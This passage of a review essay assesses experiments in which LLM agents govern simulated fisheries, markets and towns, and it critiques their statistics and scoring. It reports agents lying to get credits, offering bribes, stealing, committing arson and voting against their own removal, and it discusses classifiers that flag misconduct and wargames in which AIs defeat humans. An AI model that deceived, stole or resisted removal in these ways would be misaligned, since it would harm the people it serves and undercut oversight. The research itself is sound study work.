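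Most voters noticed the clause, since two thirds of those who saw the summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, 80 per cent mentioned the removal, and support for the deferred law fell from 74 to 35 per cent. Support for the immediate law fell from 12 to 4 per cent, so the deferred law still had more support.

Delay seems to matter more than anonymity. In a follow-up, an immediate removal got 15 per cent support when the preview described it only as affecting one agent, and 9 per cent when the preview named the agent. A delayed removal of an unnamed agent got 55 per cent. Naming the agent reduced support for delayed removals too, mostly because agents voted against removing themselves.

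A sentence in the instructions could matter just as much. When scarcity was fatal, agents voted for their own removal 91 per cent of the time after a note about their duty to the community, but only 2.5 per cent after a note about self-interest. Telling voters that removal required evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points, while telling them that the removed agent would die reduced it by 10. Agents reported ethical concerns on more than 90 per cent of ballots whichever note they received, so these concerns were a poor predictor of their votes.

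A company that lets AI agents vote on their own rules should test the design of the ballot along with the voting rule, because the ballot design is evidently part of the mechanism. People, too, may accept painful measures more readily when the measures are postponed, but this experiment doesn't show how much more readily.

### One market under five rules

Markets allow a more exact comparison because the researcher can calculate the best possible result. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) adapted the induced-value method from experiments with people, but assigned the values through instructions and paid nobody. Four buyers value one unit each at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. If the buyers with the highest values trade with the sellers with the lowest costs, the first three trades are worth 70, 45 and 5, for a total surplus of 120. A fourth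 trade would lose 35. A single price between 65 and 70 produces only the first three trades, because the third seller needs at least 65 and the third buyer will pay at most 70.

Chupilkin changed only the trading rule. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the two posted-price markets, one side names take-it-or-leave-it prices and each member of the other side picks one or passes. In the double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order, and each can accept a standing offer, post a new one or pass. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, each names a price, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each rule. The table gives the percentage of the 120 points that the agents captured.

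| Trading rule | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

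The call market did best overall, probably because it requires the least from the agents, who only have to state a reasonable price while the program finds the right trades. But the rankings differed widely between models. The double auction was the best of the five rules for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bargaining was the second-best rule for Gemini and the worst for the other three models. Someone who tested only one model could therefore have recommended the double auction or ruled it out, depending on the model.

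Bargaining did poorly partly because the rule pairs buyers and sellers at random. A buyer at 100 may meet the seller at 85 while the buyer at 50 meets the seller at 30. Averaged over all possible pairings, agents who traded whenever they could gain would capture about 101 of the 120 points, or 84 per cent. Gemini's 81 per cent is close to that limit. The other models lost much more, because both sides of a pair often held out for a better price than the other would accept.

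Human traders in a double auction usually capture well over 90 per cent of the gains, compared with 71.5 per cent here. The gap can't all be attributed to the models, because people in Smith's experiments could change their offers at any time, whereas Chupilkin's agents acted once per period. If the seller with a cost of 65 arrives first, asks for 75 and finds no takers, a human could drop the price to 68 a few seconds later and sell to the buyer who values the good at 70, but an agent has to wait for the next period. Gode and Sunder's random programs captured nearly all the gains in an auction that let them keep making offers, so being able to try again matters a great deal. A researcher would have to give models and people the same auction to find out how they differ.

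The trading rule also determined how buyers and sellers split the surplus. Unexpectedly, the side that posted prices received the smaller share. Buyers received 84 per cent of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14 per cent when buyers did. Prices alone would have been a misleading measure of efficiency. Bargaining produced prices closer to the competitive range than any other rule, but the agents completed fewer than two of the three worthwhile trades.

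### Searching for a constitution

A researcher can let a program search for better rules, as the AI Economist did with taxes, rather than compare rules that people have written. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for constitutions, by which they mean short lists of plain-English instructions ranked by priority.

Their world is a grid of 36 squares with six agents in two teams. One team needs wood to build a shelter, and the other needs stone and gems to build a market. Agents can gather, deliver, send messages, attack and steal. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has delivered the least, so at most two of the six are left after 40 turns. The score for a run is

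max(0, 0.5 · *P* + 0.3 · *V* − 0.2 · *C*),

where *P* is the share of the building work completed, *V* is the share of agents still alive at the end, and *C* measures how often agents attacked or stole, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage their opponents and hoard resources. A language model read the constitution and its results and wrote a revised version, which the program tested in two runs. The program developed three separate populations of constitutions this way for 30 rounds, exchanging the best constitutions between populations every five rounds.

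| Constitution | Work completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

Because the Overseer always removes four agents, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.3 · ⅓ = 0.6, and the search came close to it. Survival is the same in the last three rows, so nearly all of the improvement comes from faster building. The most important new rule required agents to deliver whatever they were carrying before doing anything else. Agents told to be helpful and honest had spent 62 per cent of their actions on messages and gifts, often announcing plans while holding wood they could have delivered. Under the evolved constitution, messages and gifts took up less than 1 per cent of actions.

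The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 is weak evidence that a search produces better rules than a capable model does. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print omits the score formula and includes a statement that the game has no explicit winner. Claude also had only one attempt, while the search received a score after every revision. The comparison would be fairer if Claude were given the formula and allowed to revise its draft.

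The search optimized a score that contains no term for fairness or for what the agents would choose for themselves, so it did not select for either. One of the evolved rules forbids attacks and thefts except in self-defence, on the grounds that "Minimizing conflict protects score." If the score had rewarded theft, the same search would presumably have found rules that encourage it.

The result depends on the simulated world as much as on the formula. Talking was the most reliable help in human commons experiments, but the best constitution here nearly eliminated it. Sending a message takes time that an agent in the grid could spend working, and the agents have little to negotiate because they already follow the same rules. The eight students in Ostrom's laboratory had no shared instructions and had to agree on a limit before they could keep to it. A rule against idle talk may therefore work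 well for software agents moving boxes but badly in a village.

### Rules from outside and rules from within

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested whether an evolved constitution still works when conditions change, and compared evolved constitutions with ones that the agents wrote themselves. In the self-governing groups, each agent could propose two amendments every ten turns, and the group adopted those that won a majority. Other groups had no constitution. Each condition had ten runs, with the same kind of score as before.

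| World | No constitution | Written by the agents | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 turns | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Trading game | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Public goods, fund × 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Public goods, fund × 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Public goods, fund × 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A constitution can score well even if no agents survive, which is a weakness in the score. In the longer game on the grid, the Overseer eliminated everybody over 80 turns, in every run and under every constitution. The evolved rules still scored best because the agents had finished 92 per cent of the building work by then. In the trading game, where agents haggled over goods without knowing what others wanted, no constitution made a significant difference.

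The public goods game, which works much like the one Herrmann and colleagues ran with students, gives the clearest result. Six players receive 10 tokens a round. With a multiplier of 1.5, each token paid into the shared fund benefits the group but returns only a quarter of a token to the player who gave it. The evolved constitution tells players to pay in all 10 tokens and to fine anyone who does not, which suits this version of the game. With a multiplier of 0.75, every token paid in costs the group a quarter of a token, and the same instructions make everyone poorer. The evolved constitution then went from best to worst. (Its score hardly changes because the formula divides the players' wealth by what full contributions would have earned them. The other groups' scores rise as holding back becomes the better choice.)

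At every multiplier, agents did better with rules they had written themselves than with no rules. However, they knew the multiplier they were playing with, while the search was run only at 1.5. A new search at 0.75 would probably have found different instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving rules unchanged when conditions change than against having outsiders write them. Niranjani and colleagues suggest a compromise in which agents start with an evolved constitution and can amend it.

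They also report that in 30 runs the self-governing agents never adopted a rule telling members to pay to punish each other, though the search found one. They think groups are reluctant to legislate penalties against their own members. But nearly all of these groups did adopt other penalties, such as an automatic 5 per cent deduction for contributing too little, which the program had no way to enforce. The agents may have been willing to punish but mistaken about who would do it. In Rehm's fishery, where the simulator does enforce laws, agents often proposed harsh penalties and then voted them down, which better supports the reluctance explanation.

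It is unclear whether the evolved rule on fines had any effect. In the public goods game, conflict means tokens spent on punishment, and this was zero in every run. The threat of fines may have been enough, or the agents may have contributed 10 tokens just because the constitution told them to, in which case the fines were unnecessary. Running the constitution again without that rule would show whether it made a difference.

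### Scoring misconduct

Outcomes measured in fish or tokens are easy to count, but studies of political institutions usually have to judge what agents write. The scoring method can then influence the result as much as the institution does.

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* places agents in the offices of three invented governments. The "communist" template concentrates executive power, the "socialist" one has an elected parliament and formal roles for labour organisations, and the "federal" one separates the branches of government as the United States does. A second AI model rates each segment of the transcripts for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. If any segment in a run crosses a threshold, the whole run counts as a governance failure. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed.

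| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The study concludes that the form of government matters more than the choice of model, provided that models that fail nearly everywhere are excluded. The differences between governments are large for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But excluding the other models greatly weakens the conclusion, because if an institution works only with well-behaved models, results still depend heavily on the choice of model. The study's explanation, that sufficiently capable models overwhelm any institution, is also hard to believe, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed much less often than a far less capable Qwen model with four billion parameters.

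Each percentage comes from 8 to 12 runs. A result of three failures in ten runs is consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so small differences between the percentages mean little. GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist template and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst under the federal one. Either result might change with more runs.

The three governments also differ in much more than one rule, with 21, 23 and 28 agents, different offices and different economies. A larger government can produce a longer transcript, and because one flagged segment is enough to count a run as a failure, longer runs are more likely to fail. If the judge wrongly flagged one segment in 200, a run with 100 segments would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a run with 200 segments would have a 63 per cent chance. The judge seems reasonably good. On 200 segments that people also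 rated, 82 per cent of its flags agreed with the human majority, and it caught 74 per cent of the cases the majority had found. Removing the political labels left the broad pattern of failures in place, but the researchers tried this only with GPT-5 mini.

Starting with one government and changing it a step at a time would be more informative. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) comes closer to this. It simulates a society of 17 agents, including citizens, legislators, a prime minister and a journalist, over ten legislative sessions. The agents have elaborate personalities with traumatic memories and hidden agendas, and they face a 40 per cent budget shortfall and later a water shortage. The simplest version has a weak constitution and unmoderated debate. The next adds a charter that requires legislators to include minorities, acknowledge trade-offs and put public welfare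 first. The last also adds an AI mediator that looks for compromises.

The main measure is a "Power-Preservation Index", for which a program searches speeches, bills and media reports for language about actions such as silencing the opposition or bypassing the legislature, giving more weight to graver examples. The index averaged 1.85 in the simplest version, 0.92 with the charter and 0.45 with the charter and the mediator. The number of policies enacted rose from two to six and then to nine. Because the charter was added first and the mediator second, the first fall in the index can be attributed to the charter and the second to the mediator, though the study does not include a mediator without a charter. The study also describes a version with proportional representation, but all three sets of results come from first-past-the-post elections, so they can't be used to compare voting systems.

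The index measures vocabulary, which the charter directly influences. Legislators instructed to put public welfare first will talk more about public welfare and less about crushing their opponents, whether or not they would govern any better. An agent could score very well by making speeches about fairness while sending water to its political allies. Measuring where the water went would be harder to game.

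## Long-running game worlds, AI societies and role-playing exercises

Some simulated worlds keep a record of who owns what and who did what to whom, so researchers can compare what the inhabitants say with what they do. The inhabitants also have many more choices. In a fishing game they can catch fish, talk and vote, but in a world that runs for weeks they might also burn down the town hall, found a rival town or stop turning up. Designers can therefore discover problems they would never have thought to test for. However, researchers have less control over what happens. Long runs are expensive, so there are few of them, and so much happens in each that it is hard to tell what caused the outcome.

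### Self-governing Minecraft servers

In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials and build things in a shared world made of blocks. Unpaid amateurs run many of these worlds on their own servers and decide the rules. In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) studied which rules were associated with success.

An owner adds rules by installing plugins, small programs that enforce the rules automatically. Lockette creates private property by letting players lock up their belongings. WorldBorder limits the size of the map to save disk space, and LogBlock keeps a public history of every object, which makes vandals easier to catch. Owners need such rules because vandalism is common and computing power is scarce. Each extra player needs about a gigabyte of memory, so the server is a common-pool resource.

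Frey and Sumner's program contacted 370,000 servers several times a day between November 2014 and November 2016. They dropped about 220,000 that were disconnected, 70,000 that lasted less than a month and 75,000 that did not fully report their rules. They also excluded large commercial servers, leaving a sample of 5,216. They measured success by the size of a server's core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks, and took account of how many players each owner wanted to host. The median limit was six players at once, the median core group was one person, and the median lifespan was eight weeks.

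Owners who wanted larger communities installed more rules. Large servers with more rules tended to have bigger core groups, as did those with rules for more kinds of problems. On small servers, neither was clearly related to the size of the core group. When Frey and Sumner put all their measures into one model, only the result for the number of rules held up. In that model, large servers with a greater variety of rule types tended to be less successful, which doesn't fit well with the theory that complex problems need varied institutions.

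Larger servers also relied more on plugins that give the owner more power. Frey and Sumner suggest that communities benefit from a strong administrator and that players prefer servers with one, but they found no significant link between such plugins and success on servers of any size. The data show that owners of bigger servers take more power, but not whether members benefit.

Nobody assigned the rules at random, so cause and effect could run either way. A growing core group may push an owner to add rules, or an energetic owner may both attract players and write more rules. Frey and Sumner accept this but favour the view that good rules make growth possible, since a server that keeps freezing will lose its players. That is plausible for rules about computing power but less so for the others. The sample also leaves out servers that failed within a month, which could mislead. If strict rules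 drive away most newcomers in the first weeks, the only strict servers in the sample are those that survived the loss. A researcher could avoid both problems by offering free hosting to a few hundred new owners and assigning the plugins at random.

The players also differ from citizens in that they chose their server, have little of value at stake and can leave very easily. Their player identity goes with them, which makes it easier to keep their friends. A player who dislikes a tyrannical owner can be on another server within minutes, whereas a citizen might have to emigrate. Frey and Sumner point out that easy exit may keep powerful owners well behaved, so the study's results are a poor guide to concentrated power in places that people cannot easily leave. The data also contain little about elections or juries, because every server starts under an owner with complete control.

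### A town of ten AI agents

*Project Sid* (2024) put between 10 and more than 1,000 AI agents into Minecraft, where they took on specialised jobs, followed and changed collective rules, and spread religious ideas. Its runs lasted four hours and used models from a single company. In *Emergence World*, the company Emergence AI ran its agents for 15 days and compared models from four companies.

Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations. They have over 120 tools for actions such as sending a message, writing a blog post or setting fire to a building. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by describing its achievements to the others, who vote on grants. It can also ask for gifts or steal.

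Any agent can submit a proposal at the town hall. A proposal passes when 70 per cent of the agents support it, which in a town of ten means the proposer and six others. A separate AI administrator then carries it out. The administrator can, among other things, amend the constitution, register new tools, create an agent and permanently remove one.

Four worlds each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models. All five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Crimes in the table are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks, as counted in the company's announcement, also called *Emergence World*. The proposal counts for every world except Claude's come from press reports such as Gizmodo's.

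| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 15 |

Crime alone does not seem to explain why the Grok world died out. The Gemini world had about as many crimes per day, roughly 45, and nobody there died, while the GPT-5-mini world died out with only two crimes. Agents die only when they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, so a crime can kill only indirectly, such as when a thief takes credits the victim needs to recharge. One agent in the Grok world held about 15 credits while telling everyone that it was dying and needed one more, and it never recharged. Neglecting this routine chore may explain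 the extinctions better than bad government does. The Grok model was also a version that does not reason before acting, which could make such neglect more likely.

The agents' instructions explain some of the crime. Each agent needs "influence", and the instructions list punching and intimidating others as ways to get it, though they also state that violence is criminal. They tell the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and include physical confrontation among its methods. They tell the intelligence specialist to take what it can. In the Grok world, the intelligence specialist threw the first punch. It hit the conflict mediator, who immediately hit back. About an hour later, the resource strategist, whose role includes destabilising rivals, robbed the mediator.

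The researchers included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, so the crime count partly measures how a model weighs an assigned role against a prohibition. That is useful to know, but it does not show how much crime the same agents would commit if nobody had told them to play troublemakers.

### How the voting rule behaved

In the Claude world, 98 per cent of votes were in favour, although agents were instructed not to vote for everything. The researchers treat anything above 85 per cent as a sign of rubber-stamping. Another possible explanation is the voting rule, under which a proposal passes as soon as it has enough support. If seven agents favour a proposal and the three opponents are slow to vote, it passes with no recorded opposition. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, when nine agents besides the proposer could have voted on each. More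 than a third of the possible votes are missing, and nobody knows how those agents would have voted.

The threshold's effect also changes as agents die. In a town of ten, a proposal can pass over three members' objections. If only the living count, a town of three needs all three votes, because two would be only 67 per cent. The mixed world therefore went from requiring a large majority to requiring unanimity without anyone choosing this. If the dead also counted, the three survivors could never have passed anything.

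The survivors in the mixed world proposed creating an agent called Lux to replace some of their losses. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. They spent several days preparing for its arrival, with an official welcome protocol and an open letter. When the researchers later checked the agents' honesty, they counted a claim about Lux as misinformation, even though an agent that trusted the town hall's records could have made it in good faith.

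An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The announcement calls the event a milestone for research. The vote also exposed an ordinary gap in the rules, since nobody had settled whether members may vote on their own expulsion. In Rehm's fishery, one sentence in the instructions changed most agents' votes on their own removal, so Mira's vote may not reflect a deep or lasting preference.

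### Checking what the agents said

The previous attempts to score political misconduct relied on what agents wrote. *Emergence World* also has a ledger of every credit transfer. An AI classifier flagged possible deception among 70,489 actions, and the researchers then checked each flag against the ledger and other records.

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, an agent asked for credits and claimed to have none when it still had some. The same check confirmed seven such messages in the mixed world, four in the Grok world and three in the Gemini world. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five messages, and all 29 flagged messages in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Eleven of the 29 were part of experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react.

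Without the ledger, the researchers would have made serious mistakes. Only 12 of the classifier's 28 flags in the mixed world were correct, and some of the others marked truthful reports of a theft or a fire as lies. Anyone relying on the agents' words alone would also have reported widespread corruption, because agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes. The researchers could confirm only two completed deals in all five worlds, and no completed bribes.

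The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude world until the tenth day. A test that stopped after a week would have recorded no dishonesty there, which is the best evidence in the study for running such worlds so long. The delay also weakens the researchers' suggestion that the first week largely reveals how a world will turn out. Two of the five worlds were already dead by the end of that week, so their outcomes are hardly evidence that the first week predicts later events.

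### One reported run per world

Press coverage treated the results as a ranking. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) contrasts Claude's stable democracy with Grok's extinction. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the collapse as harm to communities, "even if virtual". But Emergence AI's researchers say they make no statistical claims about which model is better.

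They have good reason for this, because they report only one run of each world. The ten agents in a world are not ten separate tests, since they react to each other, and one early punch can set off days of retaliation. If every world had a 40 per cent chance of dying out, whatever model it used, exactly two of the four single-model worlds would die out about 35 per cent of the time. Luck alone could therefore easily produce the survival figures in the table.

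Repeated runs would help rule out luck. If five Grok worlds all died out and five Claude worlds all survived, the chance of such a clean split would be only 1 in 252 by luck alone. The researchers ran each world several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but they give neither the number of runs nor their results. Publishing those would strengthen the study more than any further analysis of the five runs.

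Even then, the study would compare particular products under particular instructions. The researchers chose inexpensive models, but they used Claude Sonnet, which is larger than Claude Haiku, probably Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a "mini" or "Flash" model. They acknowledge that each company's best model might behave differently.

Agents in the mixed world behaved very differently even when they shared a model. Of the three that ran on Gemini, one committed violations in 7.8 per cent of its actions, another in 3.1 per cent and the third in 0.6 per cent. The third was the conflict mediator, so an aggressive role did not guarantee aggressive behaviour. The totals for this world are uncertain. The announcement gives 352 crimes, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the classifier counted 600 violations, partly because it included attempts and mentions.

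The researchers' most striking claim is that agents pick up bad behaviour from those around them. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world but three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. At the mixed-world rate, an agent would commit no violations in 1,826 actions about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence. All three violations came in one episode, after a Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home and set fire to the library twice. Kade threatened the arsonist and stole from it. Nobody in the Claude world had burned anything down, so Kade may have been equally ready to retaliate there but had no reason to.

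The evidence for an influence in the other direction is somewhat better. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok-only world and 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. But only three agents in the mixed world ran on Grok. They included the intelligence specialist, who had thrown the first punch in the Grok-only world, but not the conflict mediator who hit back or the resource strategist who turned to theft. Giving the same role to the same model in both kinds of world, over several runs, would separate the effect of the role from that of the other agents.

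### Playing out competition over AI

Real governments can't be put in a simulated world, so in role-playing exercises people play the governments and facilitators decide the results of their actions. These exercises are the closest thing to a simulated multipolar world at the scale of states.

The best-known example on AI is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which about four teams play governments such as the United States and China and leading technology companies. The developers published their findings in 2024, after facilitators had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises the findings. The companies usually end up in a race, and they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a very powerful system. Misinformation, bias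 and other problems appear well before AI reaches that level.

The race itself is weak evidence about the real world, because the developers designed the game around race-like conditions. They also meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The gap between what companies tell governments and what they do is more informative, since it depends on choices the players make. A governance mechanism that relies on companies' own reports would be vulnerable to the same behaviour. However, the findings draw on the experience of the games' facilitators, who are more likely to remember a dramatic game than a dull one. The 43 games also weren't repeats of a single experiment, because the players and their choices varied.

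RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants acting as senior American officials first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The participants must advise the president on how to respond.

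Participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI work or hinder China's, while others who worried more about the danger of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Two groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions under identical rules, so a handful of runs is a poor way to compare rules.

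Most of the options in the exercise also depended on whether the claims about AGI were true. Participants wanted the government to have a way of assessing this quickly, which adding another voting rule to the committee would not have provided.

No one plays China in this scenario, so it cannot bargain, bluff or refuse an agreement, and it appears only through intelligence reports. The exercise therefore tests how one government deliberates. Intelligence Rising is much closer to a multipolar world. Two other RAND reports, both titled *Infinite Potential*, use similar scenarios. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Those ten exercises had 119 participants in all, about twelve each, including senior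 officials, analysts and subject experts.

In the AI Futures tabletop exercise, one participant plays the AI and draws its goals from a range that runs from aligned to misaligned. In one game, a capable American government that took the danger seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the capable and worried power, and the AIs won easily, at least partly because China had less influence over the other players. This suggests that the success of a pause depends on who proposes it. But there was only one game of each kind, and different decisions by a few players could have reversed either result.

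Such exercises can affect policy quickly. In April 2026 the US Army held a cyber-defence wargame with technology executives, set in a dire situation in 2027. Breaking Defense reports that the game led the Army to consider giving AI agents more autonomy in wartime, under a policy that would adjust human involvement to the level of risk. A game about an overwhelming attack can show that human approval might be too slow. A sensible policy also needs an estimate of how often agents would cause damage if they did not have to wait for approval, and such a game is much less suited to providing one.

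### Finding failures and ranking mechanisms

These worlds are better at revealing unexpected failures than at ranking mechanisms, in large part because ranking takes many more runs. If a mechanism fails in one run out of five, 14 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, and even five runs give a 67 per cent chance. Showing that this mechanism is better than one that fails in three runs out of ten takes about 290 runs of each, by the usual statistical standards. Researchers can run a simulated fishery with five agents that often, but not a simulated town that takes 15 days or an exercise that needs a room full of senior officials.

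Emergence World fits this pattern. Single runs were enough to reveal a ballot that closes before opponents have voted, a threshold that becomes harder to meet as members die and an administrator that records work it has not done. But the researchers could not have ranked voting rules by running the study more often, because all five worlds used the same rule. That would only have improved the ranking of models.

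The Minecraft servers are a partial exception. Frey and Sumner had more than 5,000 communities, enough to compare rules, but the rules were not randomly assigned. Ranking mechanisms in rich worlds is therefore difficult mostly because of cost and limited control, and cheaper AI agents may make it easier.

Role-playing exercises fit the claim less well, because their designers often write the failure into the scenario. RAND's game, for example, begins with a virus escaping, so that possibility was not a finding. Participants learn instead from how people respond to the failure. Officials may find, for example, that they cannot check what a company tells them.

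A failure in a complex world may also come from the software rather than the mechanism. The missing Lux was probably a fault in the administrator, and a more reliable one might have avoided the problem. Closing ballots early is more likely to matter elsewhere, because any group that stops counting votes at the threshold will fail to record some dissent. A researcher could measure how much by running a much simpler world with ten agents, a list of proposals and two versions of the rule, one that closes each ballot at the threshold and one that keeps it open until all ten agents have voted. A few hundred runs would cost less than running the town for another fortnight.

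## Whether simulated groups behave like real ones

A few hundred runs can show how a voting rule works among ten AI agents, but a council that uses the agents as stand-ins for its residents also needs evidence that residents would respond the same way. Researchers have looked for this evidence at three levels. Some compare individual answers, such as whether an agent with a pensioner's profile fills in a survey as pensioners do. Others compare group outcomes, such as how often fifty agents and fifty villagers empty a lake of fish. A few compare the effect of a change, such as how much a new fine reduces the agents' catch and the villagers' catch. Tests of governance mechanisms need this last comparison because they are meant to find out what a different rule would do.

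### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Suppose that 60 per cent of villagers keep to their quota without a fine and 70 per cent do so with one. One simulation puts the figures at 40 and 50 per cent. Both are wrong by 20 points, but the effect of the fine, a gain of 10 points, is exactly right. Another simulation puts both figures at 65 per cent. Neither is wrong by more than 5 points, yet the fine appears to do nothing. If *e*₀ is the simulation's error under the old rule and *e*₁ its error under the new one, its error about the effect of the change is

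*e*₁ − *e*₀.

When two simulated outcomes are compared, equal errors cancel out, but errors in opposite directions add up. Knowing that each error is small therefore helps only if the new rule's effect is large by comparison, which it often isn't.

A simulated group can match a real group's outcomes for different reasons, and so may not predict how the real group will respond to a change. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks can't show how tiredness affects mental arithmetic. Similarly, real villagers may keep to their fishing quota because an inspector visits, while simulated villagers keep to it because their training made them compliant. Both lakes stay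 full. If the council then dismisses the inspector, the real villagers overfish and empty their lake, while the simulated villagers keep to the quota and theirs stays full.

Zhao and colleagues rank simulations on four levels, according to what the modeller claims and supports with evidence. The lowest level is a sandbox with no defined pattern to explain, and the second is a simulation that reproduces a defined pattern by any means. At the third level, the modeller states which parts of the simulation correspond to which real-world causes, and at the fourth, the modeller supports this with evidence. For a simulation of polarisation on social media, that evidence could include showing that weakening the recommendation algorithm reduces polarisation among the agents as it does among people. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers often show only that their agents function, for instance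 that they remember facts, and treat this as evidence for claims about the whole society.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compares how realistic language models' answers are with how accurately the models estimate the effects of interventions. It uses an experiment that had assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries either to one of 11 interventions about climate change, such as a message about scientific consensus, or to a control group. Li and Ji gave three inexpensive models each participant's profile and had them predict the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees the person got planted by completing a task. They scaled all three outcomes from 0 to 100.

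When predicting individual answers, the models were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as good as two standard regression methods fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. When predicting the effects of the interventions, the models were off by about 9 points on average and the regressions by just over 4. The models predicted effects hardly any more accurately in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic (the rank correlation was 0.10).

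Trying to make the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models how six similar people had answered, the models predicted individual answers more accurately than in any other version tested in full, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which made the models reason from a person's values to their behaviour, improved the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations without consistently improving the individual predictions. A researcher with no experiment to check against would probably have judged the prompts by their individual predictions and chosen the wrong one.

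Part of the explanation is that the simulated people were too consistent. Among real participants, belief in climate change had little to do with how many trees they planted (a correlation of 0.11). Among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. A simulated fisher who comes to believe that overfishing is wrong may therefore stop, even though a real fisher with the same belief may continue. Li and Ji tested small models on climate questions only, so the size of these errors may not carry over to other models and topics, but for any model, reproducing people's answers accurately is different from reproducing effects accurately.

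### How researchers check their simulations

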